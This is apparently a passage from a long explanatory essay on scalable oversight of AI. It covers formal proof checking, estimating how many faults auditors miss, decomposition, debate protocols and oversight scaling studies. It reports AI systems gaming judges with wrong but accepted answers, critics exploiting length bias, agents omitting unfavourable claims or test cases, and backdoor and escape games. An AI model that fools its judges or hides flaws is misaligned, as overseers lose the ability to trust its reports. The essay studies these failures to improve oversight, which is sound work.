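The checker asks the worker to add up only the two values of *y* and leave *x* as a variable. The correct answer is 8*x* + 1, which equals 1 when *x* is 0 and 9 when *x* is 1, giving a total of 10. To defend a total of 12, the worker has to offer a different line, such as 8*x* + 2. The checker then draws a random number for *x*, say 5. The worker's line gives 42, so the worker has to defend the claim that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) is 42, when it is actually 15 + 26 = 41. The worker has had to replace a false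 claim about four terms with a false claim about two, which the checker can add up itself.

This saves no work with four terms. With 40 variables there are more than a trillion terms, but the conversation takes 40 rounds. If each variable appears only to the first power, as here, the worker escapes detection in a given round only if the checker draws the one number where the false line crosses the true one. If the checker draws from a billion numbers, a false total has at most a 40 in a billion chance of passing all 40 rounds. In the last round, the claim is about a single value of the formula, which the checker can calculate alone.

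A *probabilistically checkable proof* requires no conversation. The worker writes out the whole proof once, in a long, repetitive form based on similar polynomials, and the checker reads only a few symbols at random positions. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be rewritten this way. If the claim is false, the checker can catch it at least half the time by reading a fixed number of symbols, whether the ordinary proof would have had a thousand steps or a billion.

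Both methods require the claim to be stated in exact mathematical terms. For a probabilistically checkable proof, the worker also needs a complete formal proof and has to convert it into the special form. The agent in the overnight experiment could in principle use such methods to prove that a particular program, run on particular data, printed a particular table, which would rule out invented numbers. But it could not use them to prove that its comparison was fair, because nobody has stated in exact mathematical terms what makes a comparison fair.

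### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians rarely need to sample formal proofs, because computers are fast enough to check every step. In the proof language Lean, an author states a theorem in code and then writes a proof. A small core program verifies that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results it has already checked, so the author can be an AI that nobody trusts. People using the result should also confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap.

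On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Mathematicians could accept that the theorem is true even though they still have to work out why the proof succeeds and what else they can do with its methods.

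OpenAI announced another result on the same day, but this one had to be checked by people. The company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on firm foundations. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI was keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

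Some AI results are easy enough to check on paper. In July 2026, work by the AI system Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map, which uses formulas to turn each point into another point, can always be undone if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point.

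The counterexample consists of three formulas in *x*, *y* and *z*. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brief calculation shows the determinant is always −2. But the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so you can't tell from that result which point it came from. The shortest formula is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. At one of the three points, (1, −3/2, 13/2), it gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, which matches one of the zeros in the result.

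Finding the map was much harder. A determinant built from formulas of this size could have 1,329 other coefficients, all of which must cancel, and Tao notes that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz independently checked the map in Isabelle, another proof-checking program, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

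Someone who can't do the algebra could still test whether the determinant is always −2 by substituting random numbers for *x*, *y* and *z*. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it were not always −2, and the checker drew each variable at random from a million values, the chance of getting −2 would be at most 18 in a million.

### What people still have to judge

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement means what people intended.

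Suppose an overseer wants proof that a payment system never lets an account balance fall below zero. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0. If an agent represents the balance as a natural number, the theorem is trivially true, because no natural number is negative. Lean would accept the proof even if the real system let customers spend money they didn't have.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues" (*OpenAI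 Math Collection*, 2026).

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. A famous conjecture may take a page to state, and many mathematicians know what it should say. But when an overseer wants a formal guarantee for new software, someone has to write down for the first time what the software should do, and may leave something out.

A Lean certificate also doesn't cover the paper that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", settling one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof and the written proof don't match. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four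 extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five, so the Lean version proves less. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true, school-level statement about a cubic polynomial with a wrong proof, which mixed up which of the two roots was the double one, and asked for that proof in Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right roots. An AI that has to keep revising until Lean accepts the result has a strong incentive to replace a faulty argument with a sound one. If it does, the Lean certificate is not evidence that the original argument was correct.

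The researchers don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that the Lean code probably reflects a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper.

Another program can't fully take over this last comparison. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and many individual statements are easy to translate. *Unit* (2026) also describes a proof checker that makes it easier for people to compare parts of a formal proof with a detailed written one, though it doesn't decide whether they match.

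### How much AI work is like this

The table puts five kinds of work in rough order, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Kind of work | What a weaker auditor can do | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Have a program check every step | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Code with tests | Run the tests and add new ones | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
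| Experiments | Rerun parts and compare the report with the logs | Whether the design was fair and the conclusion follows |
| Forecasts | Score them once the outcomes are in | Whether a good record carries over to new questions |
| Safety judgments | Check individual measurements | What the measurements imply about situations nobody can test |

Tests of code are also spot checks, but computers can run huge numbers of them. If a bug appears on one input in 1,000, 20 random tests find it 2% of the time and 3,000 find it 95% of the time. For a bug that appears on one input in a billion, the same 95% chance would take about three billion tests. Missing that bug may be acceptable if it affects one customer in a billion, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it on purpose. As with Lean statements, an agent that writes its own tests can leave out the case its code gets wrong.

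Rerunning an experiment exactly can confirm its numbers but may repeat its flaws. The agent in the overnight experiment did 21 training runs, and repeating them would produce the same unfair comparison. An auditor who already suspected the problem could try twenty settings for the old recipe too. That would take about as many runs as the original experiment, and deciding to do it is the step that requires competence.

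Whether an overseer can spot-check a forecast depends on how soon the outcome is known, since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2040. A single outcome can't prove a 70% forecast wrong, so the overseer needs a record of many forecasts. The overseer would need about 170 settled forecasts at 70% to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster whose predicted events happen 70% of the time from one whose predicted events happen 60% of the time.

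Safety judgments come last because they are often fuzzy tasks, and because waiting for the outcome may mean waiting for the harm.

It's hard to estimate how much AI work belongs near the top of the table, partly because one report often contains several kinds of claim. In the overnight experiment, a program can recalculate the averages, but only an expert can judge whether the comparison was fair. We may not know whether the new recipe would also help a much larger model until somebody trains one.

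AI can also make more of its own work checkable. Putting a long proof into a formal language used to take people months or years, but the Lean version of the local smoothing proof took a day. If agents can do the same for software, overseers could demand formal proofs of properties they now only test. This would help most where people can state exactly what they want.

### Estimating what auditors miss

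For everything else, the overseer needs to know how good the auditors are. The most direct way to estimate *d* is to plant known faults and count how many the auditors find. If they find 35 out of 50, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% range of about 56% to 81%. If the exercise also includes sound work, the share that the auditors wrongly flag gives an estimate of the false-alarm rate *a*. If the auditors also found 14 genuine faults, and genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about 20 genuine faults in total.

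Real faults may be much harder to find than planted ones. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) had five AI models review 100 pieces of code with planted bugs and 50 real code changes known to involve bugs. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the reviewer finds most of the bugs and raises few false alarms. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

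The true gap is probably smaller than it looks. The real changes were typically more than 20 times as long, so size explains much of the drop. The researchers also located the real bugs automatically, by assuming that any code a later fix changed had contained a bug, but fixes often include unrelated tidying. On a separate set of 50 real changes, where people had written down the problems, the same model found 41% of them and scored 0.364. One of the researchers works for VibeOps, which makes a code-review system. Developers have also replaced some of the models since the study. Even so, an overseer who had measured *d* only on bugs planted in short changes would have been badly overconfident.

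A second method needs no planted faults. Two auditors examine the same work without seeing each other's findings. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second auditor found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that the second auditor finds about half of all faults. Since that auditor found 15, there should be about 30 in total. In general the estimate is

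*N* = *n*₁·*n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each auditor found and *m* is the number they both found. Here *N* is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the auditors found 25 different faults, so about five remain. The first auditor's *d* is about 67% and the second's about 50%. Such small numbers leave a lot of room for chance, and the true total could easily be as high as 36.

The method assumes that the auditors' findings are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose the work contains another 70 faults that neither auditor can recognise. Both auditors would report the same faults as before, so the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 100 and the first auditor's *d* would be 20%. The IRS has the same problem when it compares its examiners with a hypothetical best one.

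Faults that are merely hard to find also distort the estimate. Suppose there are 20 easy faults that each auditor finds 90% of the time and 80 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. Each auditor will find about 26 faults, with about 17 in common, so the estimate will be about 26 × 26 / 17 ≈ 40 instead of 100. Two copies of the same AI model are an even worse choice of auditors. If they find the same 20 faults, the estimate is 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, as if neither had missed any.

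Using different models helps only if they miss different things. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, all five models found nothing in 19 of the 150 samples, although they came from four companies. Four of the five missed every performance bug, such as code that sends a database far too many requests. Comparing any two of those four would not have revealed that such bugs existed. An overseer who suspects a blind spot can test for it by planting faults of that kind, but can't do this for kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

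The third method is to wait and see how much of the work that auditors passed turns out to be faulty. If they found 30 faulty pieces last year, and 20 that they passed have since proved faulty, they caught at most 60% of the faulty pieces, and less if others haven't come to light. Later events can reveal kinds of fault that no auditor would have thought to plant, but by the time the estimate is available, the developer may have replaced the AI, the auditors or both.

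### Auditors who expect clean work

An auditor's *d* also depends on how hard they look, which can change with what they believe about the worker. Lijo tested this with the briefs of nine company figures. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. Lijo gave it the same 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, under different conditions.

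When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts contained errors, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. That is nine of the 12 faulty drafts, so *d* fell from 100% to 25%. The reviewer was just as competent in both cases, since it corrected every error that its lookups exposed.

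The reviewer believed the drafter's error rate was 3%, so its decision not to check made sense. Looking up all nine figures takes 27 minutes, while skipping the lookups loses an average of 18 minutes at that rate. At the true rate of 30%, skipping them loses an average of 180 minutes. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

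This was a small experiment with one AI model and no human reviewers, and the model was acting on costs that Lijo had written into its instructions. But a similar process could weaken real audits. If auditors find few errors, they may come to trust the AI and look less closely, and then they will find even fewer.

Planted errors could counteract this as well as measure it. Lijo's reviewer checked every figure when it believed at least 10% of drafts contained an error. An overseer could plant an error in one draft in ten, tell the reviewer so, and penalise it as much for missing a planted error as for missing a real one. A reviewer with the same threshold would then check every figure, even if the AI's own error rate were only 1%. Lijo didn't test this arrangement, which would use up much of the time that trusting the AI was meant to save.

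## Decomposition and debate: dividing work into parts an overseer can judge

An auditor who can't judge work as a whole may still be able to judge parts of it. Someone who couldn't say whether a multinational's accounts are right could check one invoice against one entry in the books. Decomposition means splitting work into parts that small, so that an overseer can judge each one and combine the verdicts. Several well-known proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people rely on decomposition.

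### Building up from small judgments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, explained the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021) using the example of choosing a travel destination. A person could hand smaller questions, such as what the flights cost, to a model that has learned to answer small questions as the person would. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. The person then uses the second model for harder questions, a third model learns to imitate that pair, and so on.

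*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) to denote a person answering a question with access to a model *M*. Training makes *M* imitate Amp(*M*), which gives the person a better *M* to work with. Christiano and his co-authors tested the method only on algorithmic problems, where it learned complex behaviour efficiently.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, applies a similar idea to scoring. A reward model predicts how a person would score a piece of work, and developers train other models to earn high scores from it. In the recursive version, people score difficult work with help from AI systems that learned to evaluate easier work. For the overnight experiment, one helper might summarise the logs and another check the statistics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes this hierarchy of evaluators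 as "ultimately grounded in human judgement".

The research organisation Ought studied the more basic question of whether people who each see only a small piece of a problem can solve it together. It called this factored cognition. Its experiments used no machine learning.

### Why judging every part may not be enough

All these methods need someone to find a suitable way to divide the work. An auditor must be able to understand each part without seeing the rest, and every error must lie within a part rather than in how the parts fit together. The auditors' own mistakes must also not accumulate.

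Even rare mistakes add up over many steps. If auditors judge each of 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they judge all 100 correctly only 37% of the time. An overseer who rejects any report in which a step looks wrong will reject almost every report with one bad step, but also 63% of sound reports. With the earlier gain of 100 and loss of 5,000, auditing 5.5% of reports would deter misreporting, but an honest reporter would lose 175 on average.

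Having three auditors judge each step by majority vote would raise the chance of 100 correct verdicts to 97%, as long as their mistakes were independent too.

Ought (2020) ran into this problem with much shorter arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely to be true or very likely to be false. The expert supported it with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Participants judged single steps without seeing the others, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step looked valid.

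Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full two-layer arguments, the procedure rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought picked the acceptance rule that worked best on these results. Under another reasonable rule, the procedure rejected 16 of the false claims and 12 of the true ones, which makes *d* 64% and *a* 50%. Participants often disagreed about the same step, so small changes to the rule had large effects.

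In eight of the nine cases where a false claim got through under that second rule, participants had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

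The overnight experiment has the same weakness. An agent could split its conclusion into three claims: the new recipe scored 71%, the old one scored 68%, and 71 is more than 68. All three may be true. An auditor would find the error if the list also claimed that both recipes had received equal tuning, but whoever writes the list has to know that tuning matters. If the agent writes it, the agent can leave that claim out.

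Some faults involve no false step. For example, an AI can use bisection, which approximates a number by repeatedly halving an interval, to answer a question meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step is correct, but the examiner learns nothing about whether the AI can do the analysis. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a checker that looked for faulty steps was poor at detecting such shortcuts. Only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one.

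Even when every error lies inside a part, an auditor needs to know which parts to examine, because a random audit may miss the faulty ones. Suppose an auditor has a 5% chance of noticing a report's flaw when reading the whole report, and a 90% chance when examining the faulty part. If only one of the report's 100 parts is faulty, an auditor with time for five random parts finds the flaw 4.5% of the time, slightly less often than by reading the whole report.

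### An opponent who names the part

Debate gives another AI the job of finding the faulty part. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AIs argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. Each is rewarded only if the judge sides with it, so each has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's case. In the last example, if an opposing AI locates the faulty part 80% of the time, the auditor's chance of exposing it rises from 4.5% to 72%.

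*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about code might go. One AI submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a library of existing code, claiming that the library doesn't behave that way. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company's live system runs a different version. The judge can now look up the version number without reading the rest of the change.

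Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge might have to read. Suppose one debater writes out a calculation with about a million simple steps, each combining two earlier bits into a new one. The opponent names a step it says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the step, then three more for its two inputs and claimed output. If only one step were wrong, checking 20 steps at random would find it only about once in 50,000 tries. As with a probabilistically checkable proof, the judge reads very little, but here an opponent chooses what the judge reads.

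This result assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so an honest one always finds the error, and that the judge never misreads those 23 bits. For conversations between a person and a single AI, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers guarantees that allow for human mistakes. These guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and whoever uses the method has to supply both figures.

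### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of debate with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers designed a remedy that would be impossible with human experts, in which the system saves a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. They had no remedy for another tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument.

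The number 8,633, used earlier, is the product of 89 and 97. Anyone with a computer can show, without finding either factor, that it isn't prime. If it were prime, dividing 2 to the power of 8,632 by 8,633 would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 7,020. A dishonest debater might still insist that the number is prime, and split the claim into two parts, that it has no factor from 2 to 50 and that it has none from 51 to 92. The ranges stop at 92 because if the number has factors, one of them must be below 93. The opponent knows that at least one half of the claim is false and, because the number is so small, can quickly find the factor 89.

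If the number has several hundred digits, the opponent might be able to prove that factors exist but have no practical way to find them. It could then say only that one of the two halves must be wrong. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and almost every piece the judge examines will be true.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a careful judge, who could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But they believed they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the argument will soon contain several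 false claims, but even the debater may not know which ones are false.

This can look just like an honest debate to the judge. One side says every step is very probably right, and the other says there is a mistake somewhere but can't locate it. A dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two that each had about 30 steps before they were half finished, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

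Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false. If so, debate would be no better than spot checks for long arguments that a single error can invalidate.

One way around the problem is to require the complete argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters must write out everything a person would need to judge the claim. For the software change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

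### Putting a probability on each part

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover earns points by correctly identifying errors in the estimates, and the estimator loses the same number.

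Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the estimate is off by at most 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, because to gain more it would now have to know where the estimator is wrong.

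The estimator can't win by doubting everything. If it gives a true subclaim a 20% chance, an honest prover can pursue that subclaim down to a step that a person confirms. The points at stake grow with each level, so the prover still ends with a net gain in points even if it shows the estimator was wrong only at a late level.

But a dishonest estimator can make a true conclusion look doubtful by slightly underestimating the probability of each subclaim. Suppose a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, and they are. If the estimator gives each a 93% chance and treats them as independent, it gives the conclusion only a 48% chance, although each estimate is off by just seven points. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts cause only small errors about the whole. Formally, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part has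 at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong.

Suppose 200 of 300 studies support a drug, and the claim is that most studies support it. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so *ρ* is 200/50, or 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. An argument that fails if any one of its ten parts is wrong has a *ρ* of 10.

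A developer would need to run roughly *ρ*ᵏ debates over *k* levels of splitting to get a useful training signal. For three levels, this is about 64 debates if every level is as stable as the drug example, and about 1,000 if every level needs all of its ten parts. Picking a path at random would also take about 1,000 debates to reach a single flaw among 1,000 final steps. The protocol therefore saves a lot of work when many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, but none when a long argument depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could put mathematical claims into Lean and keep this kind of debate for the rest.

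If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose even though its claim is true, but a dishonest prover still can't win on average. An overseer who uses the protocol may therefore reject good work, but shouldn't end up rewarding bad work. This guarantee applies to average rewards in training, not to the verdict in each debate.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists and needs limited computation, but constructing it as the proof does would require knowing the right answers. We don't yet know whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. The theorem also assumes that people judge the final step correctly. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revision that corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

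### Evidence that has to be weighed together

Judging each part of an argument correctly isn't always enough to judge its conclusion. For example, if ten reassuring safety papers rely on the same theory, a person could judge each one correctly and still not know how much reassurance they provide together. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine such correlated evidence. Debate works best when the conclusion must be true if the parts are.

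A debate opponent could name the shared theory as the part to check. The judge would then have to estimate how likely the theory is to be false, which may be as hard as the original question. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can express how subclaims depend on each other, but it has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations and forty have more than a trillion, so the method suits small groups of subclaims but not a large body of research.

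Bowkis and colleagues also point out that some parts will still require difficult judgments, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about its successor. They think decomposition is useful as long as people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) review experiments on AI debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2018, the only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Later experiments used questions about long texts that the judge couldn't read. In 2022, short debates between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. By 2024, researchers had found clear benefits when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge, but mixed results when everyone had the same information. An auditor who has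 all the logs but doesn't understand them is closer to the second situation.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

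Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, right or wrong, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. So people learned something from hearing both sides, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An auditor with that accuracy on both sound and faulty reports would have a *d* of 0.576 and an *a* of 0.424. With the usual gain and loss, the overseer would have to audit about 13% of reports to deter misreporting, and an honest reporter would lose 279 on average.

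When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. At that accuracy, the required audit rate would be about 6.5% and the honest reporter's loss would be 113. Discussion within a group was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn than the human participants.

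Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had five weaker models judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic. The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic had spoken, treating the critic's opinion as testimony. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

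Debaters may not need to compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weaker judge can verify. This is easier for the judge than deciding a contest in persuasion, but two AIs that share a mistake would have no disagreement to resolve.

These experiments used models without further training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model through debate on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether its solutions were correct, without seeing the correct answers. When the judge read only the solution, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%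 with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle points harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

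### When the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how oversight worsens as the overseen AI becomes more capable than its overseer. The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for every one it loses. They had many pairs of models play four games that stand in for oversight, then fitted curves to the results. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming the best plan for overseeing the stronger model, either directly or through intermediate models.

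| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading the arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate is far higher than the other three, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, whereas random play in the other games almost never succeeds. All four estimates fall as the gap grows, with debate approaching 50%.

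More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than defenders did, because stronger models more often wrote a working backdoor, not because they hid it better. The models were prompted to play their roles, and developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

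Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If three checks each have an independent 90% chance of success, all three succeed about 73% of the time. The best number of checks therefore depends on the task, and for some tasks it is one.

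The size of the gap between the AI and its overseer may matter less than how good the overseer is. Wang (*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, 2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using other small models as judges. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Even the best judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

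Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally fooled less often in the end. In two comparisons Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the model it was judging was fooled sooner, the opposite of what a theory based on the gap predicts. Twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. Still, an overseer who knows only that the auditor is more capable than the AI doesn't know *d*.

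### An AI assistant as the hired specialist

An overseer can use an AI critic without running a full debate. The critic reads the work and points out possible faults, and a human auditor makes the final judgment. The critic's job is much like that of a specialist whom a company's auditors hire to examine an oil field, but it costs far less and can look at every report.

Suppose an auditor working alone catches 30% of faulty reports and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. An assistant flags 80% of the faulty reports that the auditor would have missed and 20% of the sound reports that the auditor would have passed. The results depend on what the auditor does with those flags. In the second row of the table, the auditor checks each flag and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the false ones. In the last row, the assistant never flags anything, and the auditor becomes less careful, making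 half as many correct findings and half as many mistaken ones as before.

| How the auditor works | *d* | *a* | Audit rate needed | Average loss to an honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.30 | 0.05 | 8% | 20 |
| Checks each flag | 0.80 | 0.07 | 2.7% | 9 |
| Accepts every flag | 0.86 | 0.24 | 3.2% | 39 |
| Relaxes because the assistant flags nothing | 0.15 | 0.025 | 16% | 20 |

An auditor who checks the flags gets most of the extra detection with few extra false alarms. This works only for faults the auditor can recognise once the assistant points them out. For other faults, the auditor has to either trust the assistant or ignore the flag.

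The overseer then has to decide whether to trust the assistant, just as a company's auditors have to assess a specialist's knowledge and objectivity. An assistant built from the same model as the worker may miss the same faults. One that is rewarded for finding faults may invent them, as the critic in Kenton and colleagues' early runs had an incentive to do. An assistant aiming to get the work approved could keep quiet about the faults it finds. A human specialist might do any of these things too, but one specialist doesn't usually examine every report in a company, whereas one AI assistant might.

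An overseer can reduce this dependence by asking for claims that the auditor can check. The auditor can check "the old recipe had one training run and the new one had twenty" at a particular place in the logs, whereas "the comparison is unfair" is an opinion. The auditor still has to do the checking, and in the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit, the judges checked far less often when they had a critic.

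People also have to measure how often the assistant is right, which takes some of the labour it was meant to save. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares the cost of estimating a fault rate using an AI judge with the cost of using random human audits. Even an AI judge that costs nothing to run saves money only if measuring its errors takes fewer human audits than measuring the fault rate directly.

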